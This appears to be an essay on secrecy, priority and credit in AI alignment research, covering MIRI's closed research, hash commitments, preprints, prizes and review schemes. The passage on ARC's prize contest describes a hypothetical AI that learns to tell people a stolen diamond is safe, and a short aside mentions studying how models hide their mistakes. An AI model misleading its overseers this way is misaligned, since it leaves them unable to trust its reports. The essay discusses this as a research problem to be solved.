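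Jessica Taylor (2021) described a more personal cost in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and saw it become more secretive, but left before it announced its policy. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and belonged to the same social circle.

Taylor recalled that researchers weren't supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would then have to admit having one. Instead, they were to tell an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also said she was discouraged from writing a blog post about when human-level AI might arrive, on the grounds that open discussion would make it arrive sooner.

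In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode and went into hospital. She had come to believe that she could cause enormous harm through subtle acts of thought. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she wrote that MIRI's secrecy had contributed to her illness. Her job involved thinking about terrible futures, and she felt unable to talk about them with most people. She also mentioned other influences, including psychedelic drugs and lost sleep.

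Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Taylor had left out important context. He attributed her illness and several others mainly to a group of MIRI's critics who, he wrote, encouraged people to distrust MIRI and take drugs. He acknowledged he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. Taylor answered that she had taken psychedelics before she knew the group's central figure well, and that talking to him about problems at work had been a relief.

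Soares believed Jessica Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt she had misunderstood him in several conversations. He remembered the researchers themselves asking for closed projects, then arguing at length about whether even a project's list of members should be private, until he told them to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule announced from above at a meeting and complaining about it, though she thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

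Nobody can tell from forum posts what caused a person's illness. The dispute about the rule is narrower, since both sides remember that people worried about revealing who was working on what. If Taylor is right about the rule, it undermined MIRI's best argument for keeping research private, that researchers think more freely when they can say anything to their colleagues.

One reader thought it made no sense to keep secrets from colleagues who understood the danger and needed to build on each other's ideas. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies do this because even trustworthy people slip up, and a leak does less damage if each person knows only what their own work requires. But a soldier's superiors generally know why something is secret. Taylor's most serious criticism was that MIRI's staff and donors couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information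 they needed was also secret.

Independent researchers have no manager who can withhold information from them, but they may have nobody to discuss a frightening idea with and no colleague to notice if they are becoming unwell.

### Does alignment need many people?

Beren Millidge, a co-author of the 2022 post on sparse autoencoders, thought that secrecy was damaging alignment research more widely. His *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) argued only against the overuse of secrecy. He wrote that anyone who found a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep it quiet. Ines's method cuts costs by a third, so the same budget goes 1.5 times as far. Millidge didn't say how large a gain between the two would justify secrecy.

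He mainly argued that sciences advance when many people build on each other's results, and very seldom because one genius solves everything. Albert Einstein was working in a Swiss patent office in 1905, and he would have had nothing to build on if physicists had shown their work only to professors at a few elite universities. Likewise, if only people already expert in 2012 had been allowed to see new machine-learning results, most of those who have since improved the field could never have entered it.

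Millidge didn't think a circle of trusted insiders would fix this. The insiders would soon have more requests for advice than they could answer, and there was no reason to expect the people who happened to be prominent early on to have most of the necessary ideas. Capabilities researchers were sharing freely and could test their ideas quickly, so a secretive alignment field would fall further behind.

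One LessWrong user replied that alignment is more like a single engineering project than a science. Its builders don't need to know everything, only enough to make one thing work, and small groups do build large things such as compilers and game engines. They also have to finish before somebody else builds dangerous AI. On this view, openness doesn't help if it would let alignment researchers succeed eventually but makes them run out of time first.

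Another user thought that a few deep ideas drive most fields, and that a small group can find them even if applying them takes thousands of people. The favourite example was Claude Shannon, who published his mathematical theory of information in 1948. Readers argued about how much sooner the world got the theory because of him. One pointed to Ralph Hartley's related work from 1928 and thought somebody else would soon have made Shannon's practical discoveries. Another knew of nobody who had been close to his central results.

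The need to solve alignment before dangerous AI arrives doesn't show that secrecy is the better strategy, because secrecy may delay alignment by more than it delays dangerous AI. The compiler comparison also omits that people who write compilers rely on decades of published work and can run the program to see whether it works. MIRI's closed team was trying to invent its foundations and had no such test. Its failure is only one case, but it is the one that best fits the argument for a small private group.

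### Measured costs in other sciences

Geneticists have better figures. In *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002), Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed scientists at the 100 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. They got 1,849 replies (a 64% response rate), 1,240 of them from geneticists.

Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or further information about published work, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Scientists refused about 10% of all such requests. 28% of geneticists said refusals had left them unable to confirm published research. Only 12% admitted to refusing a request themselves, perhaps because a few people turned down many colleagues or because some had forgotten.

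Of those who admitted withholding, 80% said it took too much effort to supply what the other person wanted. They also withheld to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish (64%) or their own (53%). The survey covers only work that had already been published, so it doesn't measure ideas that scientists never mentioned. But it suggests that inconvenience causes a lot of withholding. An alignment researcher may likewise leave an experiment unshared mainly because tidying the code would take a week, rather than because of concerns about danger or credit.

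In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2013) estimated how much research never happened because a company restricted its data, something a survey can't show. She compared human genes that a public project sequenced first with genes that the company, Celera, sequenced first. Celera restricted the use of its data on those genes until the public project sequenced them too, usually within a couple of years. Williams found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30%. Celera sold access to its data, so complete secrecy might have reduced both further.

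Wartime patents are a closer comparison because the secrecy was meant to prevent harm. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. The government had legal power over those inventors, though, while an alignment researcher who stays silent can't stop a company from finding the same idea.

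### When the companies go quiet

Other people's secrecy also hurts independent researchers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its own staff to publish. Seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was most reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

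The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard by academics at Stanford and other universities, found a similar trend, with companies' average score for openness about their models falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The researchers had changed some of the criteria, so part of the fall may be due to harder criteria. The companies disclosed especially little about training data and computing power.

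An outsider can spend months on a problem that no longer exists. Suppose a researcher studies how a public model hides its mistakes, but the company has already changed its training so that newer models hide them differently. The company's engineers could have explained this in five minutes, but the researcher may not find out until the next model is released, or ever. The strongest models may not be public. Outsiders could read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, but couldn't study the internal model behind it.

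Withholding affects some researchers more than others. Outsiders can examine fairly recent systems in detail when the weights are freely downloadable, and companies still publish a good deal of alignment research. Theoretical work may also go out of date more slowly than experiments on one model. Someone working on Cartesian frames, for example, loses little by not knowing how a company prepares its training data.

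An AI company can read everything Ines posts, but she can read only what the company chooses to release. If she withholds her method as a safety precaution because she guesses that no company has it, several companies may already have been using it for a year.

### Why nobody can add up the costs

Suppose a researcher keeps an idea secret, and three years later nobody appears to be using it. Secrecy may have prevented a disaster, the idea may never have worked, or a company may have found it independently and be using it without telling anyone. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, and usually the researcher can't either.

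The harms are just as hard to see. A stranger who could have saved six months with a withheld idea doesn't know it existed. A discouraged beginner who leaves the field doesn't appear in anybody's results. Even when a secret project fails, as MIRI's did, its leaders can't say what an outside critic would have noticed. One researcher pointed out in the discussion of Millidge's essay that people can therefore be very bad at judging infohazards for a long time without being corrected.

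The known cases are also unrepresentative. Harm from published ideas can attract public attention, as with RLHF, but harm that secrecy prevented can't. People are also more likely to write about a secret project that left them unhappy than about one that went reasonably well.

The most useful indirect evidence would come from old secrets that are no longer sensitive. If researchers released these ideas with their original dates, others could check how many had worked and how long it had taken someone else to publish them. If most reappeared within months, secrecy would have delayed them little, but if many stayed undiscovered for years, it would have had a larger effect, for better or worse. Gross could study wartime secrecy because the government kept records and lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. MIRI has records of its closed research and has given up on most of it, so it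 may be able to do something similar.

When researchers withhold an idea, they could also write down how soon they expect someone else to find it. After a few dozen cases, they would know whether they tend to overrate their originality. This wouldn't reveal discoveries that companies keep to themselves, but it would catch some obvious mistakes.

Evidence of lost work would be easier to collect. A survey could ask alignment researchers how often they had started a project and later learned that somebody had privately tried it, and how many months they had lost. It could also ask those who withheld results whether they did so from fear of harm, fear of being scooped or lack of time. It would also help to compare how many serious errors outsiders find in projects long kept private and in similar open ones, though the people running the private projects would have to give outsiders access.

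Evidence that secrecy had prevented harm would be harder to find. The best might be a case in which a researcher withheld an idea and a company adopted it soon after learning of it through a leak or late publication. That would show that the company wanted the idea and hadn't already had it, so withholding it had probably delayed its use. Only the company's engineers could confirm this, and they would need their employer's permission to talk.

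## How can researchers get credit without keeping ideas secret?

A researcher who fears losing credit needs proof that they had an idea by a certain date. Centuries before computers, scientists found ways to create such proof without revealing their ideas.

### Anagrams and sealed envelopes

In 1610 Galileo thought he saw a small companion on each side of Saturn, because his telescope was too weak to show its rings clearly. He wanted to keep observing before he announced anything, but he also wanted to be first, so he sent other astronomers 37 jumbled letters. In the right order, they made a Latin sentence meaning that he had observed the highest planet to be triple. If anybody else announced the discovery, Galileo could unscramble the letters to show that he had made it earlier.

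Johannes Kepler tried to solve the puzzle by rearranging all 37 letters into a different Latin line about Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. Since the same letters fitted two different discoveries, a less honest astronomer could have waited to see which one was confirmed and then produced the matching sentence.

Robert Hooke published the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv" in 1676. Two years later he revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, or "as the extension, so the force", the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the pull on it. Newton sent Leibniz a similar anagram the same year Hooke published his. Its solution described a kind of problem Newton could solve but didn't include his method, and the anagram didn't prevent their dispute over calculus.

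In the eighteenth century the French Academy of Sciences began accepting sealed notes from scientists. It recorded the date of each deposit and kept the note sealed until the author wanted it opened. Because a note could explain a discovery in full, nobody could later interpret it as describing a different one.

Sealed notes can also stay sealed for too long. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a young mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy his work on the mathematics of random motion. He died that June, and the Academy didn't open the envelope until 2000, so nobody could use his work for sixty years. It contained early versions of results that the Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô had since published independently, and Doeblin eventually got some credit.

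### Hash commitments

Ines can make a sealed note of her own in a few minutes, at no cost, with a hash commitment. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different result. Its designers intended that nobody should be able to work backwards from a fingerprint to the file, or find two files with the same fingerprint. The procedure has four steps:

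1. Write a text file that describes the idea in enough detail for someone else to carry it out, and include your name.
2. Add a long random string to the file, such as 32 characters chosen at random from the digits and the letters a to f.
3. Run SHA-256 on the file and post the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable public date.
4. When you are ready, release the exact file. Anyone can then run SHA-256 on it and check that the fingerprints match.

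Without the random string, a rival might be able to guess the text. If Ines's file contained one short sentence about how to choose training examples, the rival could use a laptop to quickly generate millions of plausible sentences, hash each one and look for a match. The random string from step 2 makes this impractical because it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even a rival who had guessed her sentence exactly and could test a billion billion strings a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

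The researcher has to keep an exact copy of the file, because the proof fails if a word processor changes even the quotation marks. The text should include her name, because otherwise somebody else could copy her fingerprint, post it and later claim the file as theirs. The date also has to come from a record she can't alter. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing a weekly fingerprint of its customers' records in the *New York Times*, so anyone who wanted to fake a date would have had to change every library's copy of the newspaper. A forum post is weaker evidence if its author can edit it without leaving a trace.

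A hash shows that Ines had the file by a certain date, but not that the idea is good or even hers, since she could have heard it from a friend the day before.

An author can also easily cheat by making many commitments. Suppose someone posts fingerprints of 100 speculative ideas, each with an independent 3% chance that later research will confirm it. The chance that all of them fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. The author can then open one successful file, leave the other 99 sealed and appear unusually good at predicting results. Readers should ask how many fingerprints an author has posted and what happened to the rest, although a determined cheat could use several accounts. An honest author can promise at the start to open every file by a fixed date.

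For Ines, a hash would be most useful if a larger team published her training method next month. She could reveal the hashed file to show a funder that she hadn't copied the team's paper, much as structural biologists can with the deposit dates in their archive. But she probably couldn't claim priority in the usual sense, because scientists give that to the first person to share an idea with them, and they can't cite, test or improve a hash.

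### Posts, preprints and deposits

Ines could also prove her date by releasing the idea itself.

| Way of recording a date | Can others use the idea straight away? | Main drawback for an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | No | It earns no recognition until the author opens the file |
| Forum post | Yes | Academics often miss it |
| arXiv preprint | Yes | A new author may have to find an endorser |
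| Repository deposit | Yes, unless the author delays access | Few people will come across it |

The last option is flexible because repositories such as Zenodo let an author deposit a file now and set a later date for its release. The title and deposit date are public from the start. With a deposit, unlike a hash, the file becomes public on schedule even if the author loses their copy or loses interest. If Doeblin had been able to set a five-year limit on his envelope, mathematicians could have read its contents in 1945.

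*Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) divides priority into two parts. An author first discloses a discovery publicly, and other scientists then assess whether it is correct and important. Biology journals traditionally did both at once, so authors had to wait for reviewers before they could establish a date. Vale and Hyman recommend disclosing the work in a preprint and leaving the assessment to journals and other readers. A hash is a poor substitute for publication because it neither discloses the discovery nor lets others assess it.

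Many scientists worry that a preprint will help a rival overtake them. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that about 2% of respondents to a survey by bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, said they had lost priority or their choice of journal by posting a preprint. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* gives a figure of 0.7% from the 2019 survey for losing their choice of journal alone. Both figures are reassuringly low, but the biologists most afraid of rivals may never have posted a preprint, and casual readers can still overlook which team was first.

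The guide also describes a case in which a preprint prevented a race. The biologist Josh Hardy saw a preprint from another group doing similar work and contacted them. The two groups coordinated their submissions, and both papers appeared in the same journal. They could hardly have done this if each had seen only a fingerprint of the other's work.

### A contest with and without sharing

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) tested whether sharing early leads to better work, using a two-week programming contest on TopCoder, where programmers compete for prizes. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that quickly and accurately identified the gene segments in each of 100,000 genetic sequences. A computer scored every entry.

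The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and slightly under half were professionals. Boudreau and Lakhani divided them at random into three groups of similar skill. Members of the closed group could see one another's scores but not their code. Members of the open group could read the full code of each solution as soon as someone submitted it. The third group worked under the closed rules for one week and the open rules for the next.

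Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the closed group, all of it went to the people who wrote the five best solutions. In the open group, winners had to say whose earlier code they had used and how much of their solution came from it. They shared half the money, and the other half went to the people they credited most.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
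| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing made people less active but produced a much better winning solution. Participants in the open group submitted about three solutions each, compared with seven in the closed group, and reported working 10 hours instead of 14. But 30 of the 33 read other people's code, and on average they looked at 34 solutions. They soon settled on the approaches that worked and improved them together. The median score was slightly lower than in the closed group, so the benefit went mostly to people near the top.

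Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version only once, so chance may have affected the results. If the rules did not affect how many people took part, a gap as large as 46 against 33 would still occur about one time in nine. The much larger gap in the number of solutions is harder to explain by chance. First place in the open group paid $250 a week instead of $500, which may also have discouraged some people from taking part.

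The contest handled credit better than science usually does. Winners lost nothing by naming the people they had borrowed from, and those people got paid. A scientist who admits that half of a method came from somebody's forum post may look less original, and so has a reason to be vague about sources. An alignment contest could use the same payment rule, which addresses the fear of losing credit and, unlike a citation, pays the person credited.

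The lesson for alignment also depends on the problem. Ines's training method resembles the contest because other people could measure the savings and build on whatever worked best. Many conceptual problems in alignment have no such score, and if everyone adopts a popular approach that is wrong, they may lose years. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest sharing early where people already know roughly which approach is best, and later where it is more valuable to try many. A compromise may work, since the third group tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score. Alignment researchers could similarly work apart for a few months and then compare everything.

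### What scientists do before they publish

Most scientists already share some results before publication. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018) surveyed 7,103 university researchers in nine fields for *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*. In seven of the fields, more researchers disclosed results this way than didn't. They did it to get feedback, gain credit and attract collaborators.

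However, they usually waited until the work was well advanced. Only about 6% shared early concepts, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*. Some also left crucial results out of their public talks. Many people in a survey like this can therefore count as open while still hiding what a rival would most like to know.

Chemistry World's *Study reveals that preprints are a force to be reckoned with* reports that fear of being scooped was the most common reason for withholding, and that assistant professors shared less than their senior colleagues. But about 30% of respondents had at least thought about using disclosure to deter competitors. Announcing that a result is nearly finished may persuade others to work on something else.

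Social scientists were the most likely to share before publication, and computer scientists and engineers the least. The result for computer scientists is surprising, given how many of their papers appear on arXiv. Possibly they share less because their conferences publish quickly, which leaves less time to share beforehand. Some publishers also restrict early disclosure. Thursby and colleagues found that researchers' beliefs about norms, competition and commercial value accounted for about 70% of the differences between fields. These are correlations, but they suggest that a field could become more open if its members expected openness of one another.

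The survey covered only university staff, and an independent researcher on a short grant probably has more reason to be careful than an assistant professor.

### Journals that accept scooped papers

Another approach is to reduce the penalty for publishing second. Since 2018, the journal *PLOS Biology* has considered papers that confirm or extend a result published elsewhere up to six months earlier. This is known as scoop protection, and the journal *eLife* offers it too. In structural biology, teams that were scooped lost citations mostly because of the journals they ended up publishing in, so these policies address a large part of the problem.

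There seems to be no public evaluation of how the policies have changed authors' behaviour. The closest thing is a computer simulation by Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues, described in Lab Manager's *Reforming the 'Scoop' System That Hurts Science*. The simulated scientists chose which questions to study, how much data to collect and when to publish. Those who earned more had more influence on how later scientists behaved. When being scooped was heavily penalised, the scientists rushed out small, unreliable studies. With scoop protection, they took longer and collected more data.

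Protection also led some simulated scientists to keep studying a question after several others had answered it, so the group as a whole investigated fewer questions. Even with protection, scientists ran many small studies if new projects took little effort to start and negative results were well rewarded. Tiokhin therefore suggests requiring more work at the start of a project, such as having other people criticise the research plan before any data comes in.

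People behaved somewhat like the simulation in a simple game. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, volunteers gathered evidence before guessing the answer to a problem. Those who could lose the reward to a faster competitor gathered less evidence and guessed less accurately. There was no clear sign that competition made them work harder.

Extra studies of the same question might help alignment, where researchers seldom publish replications. Scoop protection could have given the group with the unpublished OthelloGPT result a reason to write it up. But it would do little for someone who posts on forums or arXiv. It would matter more at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers judge novelty. It also addresses only the fear of losing credit, since a company can use a paper whether it came first or second.

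### Prizes for alignment ideas

Prizes can reward researchers for publishing ideas long before they are ready for a journal. The first round of the AI Alignment Prize, held at the end of 2017, required entrants to publish their work online. The organisers received more than 40 entries and divided $15,000 among six winners.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera, so that people watching the screen would see nothing wrong. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but if people train it to give answers that look right to them, it might learn to say the diamond is safe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows.

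Entrants could win $5,000 to $50,000 without solving the whole problem if ARC couldn't immediately defeat their proposal with a counterexample, meaning a situation in which the AI would still learn to mislead people. ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

About 28% of the proposals therefore earned something, and the average across all 197 was about $1,400, which is good pay for a weekend's work but not for two months'. A $5,000 prize would support Ines for a little while, and she could mention it in her next grant application.

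ARC wrote that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. It discussed the entries by approach, along with the counterexamples, and paid many people whose ideas overlapped. This is kinder than paying only whoever submitted an idea first, and it makes entrants less afraid of being beaten by a day. The overlap also suggests that keeping such an idea secret would often have protected little. But the entrants had all read the same long report from ARC, which explained the problem and several failed solutions, so they were more likely to think alike than people starting from nothing.

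Of the remedies for lost credit, prizes come closest to addressing the fear that a company will take an idea without paying, because the author gets some money whatever the company does later. But the amount depends on what the judges think of the idea, and it may be tiny compared with the idea's commercial value. Prizes also work only for problems that a funder has already chosen. When Ines thought of her way of selecting training examples, nobody was offering a prize for it.

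### Yearly reviews on LessWrong

LessWrong gives some recognition to older work through an annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous year. The delay gives people time to see which ideas last. *Review AI Alignment posts*, an appeal for more reviewers, says that users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. It expresses hope that the review could make up for the field's lack of a proper review process.

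Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom the appeal mentioned as a supporter of more review, was doubtful. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated conclusions without arguing for them. But reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect them to. He thought they would mostly repeat "the same old cruxes" about which research is worth doing, when readers need someone to check the details.

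One commenter replied that reviewers don't need to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. Another commenter suggested splitting each review into a section on whether the work matters and a section on whether its details are sound, because forum discussions usually address the first question far more than the second. A third thought the timing of reviews might be wrong, since detailed criticism is most useful soon after publication, but it takes a couple of years to see whether an idea was important.

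Time was also a problem. Shah already gave authors private feedback on papers, and guessed that making it public would take about ten times as much work, because a public review has to make sense to people with very different backgrounds and Shah would hold it to a higher standard. Much of the field's best criticism may therefore stay in private documents, even though nobody is trying to keep it secret.

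The review can still correct the record, as it did for the 2022 post on sparse autoencoders. This helps an author who fears that people will forget an early forum post, but the correction comes at least a year later, long after Ines's grant would have run out.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, is meant to combine the speed of a forum with the standing of an academic journal. Its senior editors include Hadfield-Menell and Kosoy, and Christiano is one of its advisers. A charitable fund is paying for most of its first year.

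Reviewers of scientific papers are normally unpaid, and readers never learn their names. The Alignment Journal plans to pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One tentative scale starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early would earn $600. The journal may change the scale or stop paying reviewers if the scheme has bad effects, such as arguments over which reviews count as excellent.

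Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors, and the journal intends to publish their names if it accepts the paper. One of them gets $300 to write a short guide for readers that explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. If the authors object to the wording and can't reach a compromise, they can withdraw the paper. For an unknown author, a few signed paragraphs from a respected expert might be worth more than acceptance, because a funder can learn from them what the author contributed.

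The organisers tested a cheaper version at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the readers' guide, which came to about $850 a paper. Authors and reviewers quarrelled very little over the guides, though the organisers had expected them to. The first reviews arrived promptly, but later replies were slower. The test had no unpaid group for comparison, and a conference deadline would have hurried people anyway.

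The Alignment Journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). That day, its website listed four papers as under review and none as published. The journal had filled three of the nine reviewer places for those papers, so it is too early to say whether paying reviewers attracts enough good ones.

The Alignment Journal's rules suit some independent researchers better than others. It doesn't demand strict novelty, which should help an author who has narrowly lost a race to publish, and it asks for more negative results, including refutations of published work. But it wants claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. Editors will reject training techniques justified mainly by performance, which probably rules out Ines's cheaper training method unless she can explain in general terms why it works.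 The journal has no plans yet to publish replications of experiments.

The journal requires authors to post a preprint under their own names before they submit, which protects their claim to priority during review. Independent researchers who can't post on arXiv may be able to use another repository the journal accepts, such as SSRN or PhilPapers, but it doesn't accept Zenodo.

### Credit for an idea that might be dangerous

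None of these ways of getting credit addresses the fear that publishing could cause harm. Posts, preprints, contests and journals all give Ines credit for telling people what she found, and usually more credit if she tells them early. If her training method would help companies build stronger models sooner, a fairer credit system only makes publishing more tempting.

A hash at least lets a researcher stay silent and keep some evidence that the idea was hers. She should post the hash without any hint of what the method does. If another team then publishes the method, she can publish her file without doing much further harm. But if nobody does, she gets no credit until she releases the idea herself, and every new grant application gives her another reason to release it.

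A funder could reduce that pressure by rewarding work that stays private. Ines could use a hash to prove when she had the file and show it only to a couple of discreet readers, in stages if necessary. They could then tell the funder in confidence whether the method works and how difficult it was to find. She would get no citations, and the readers might still leak the idea or misjudge it. But she could win her next grant based on the work without publishing it.
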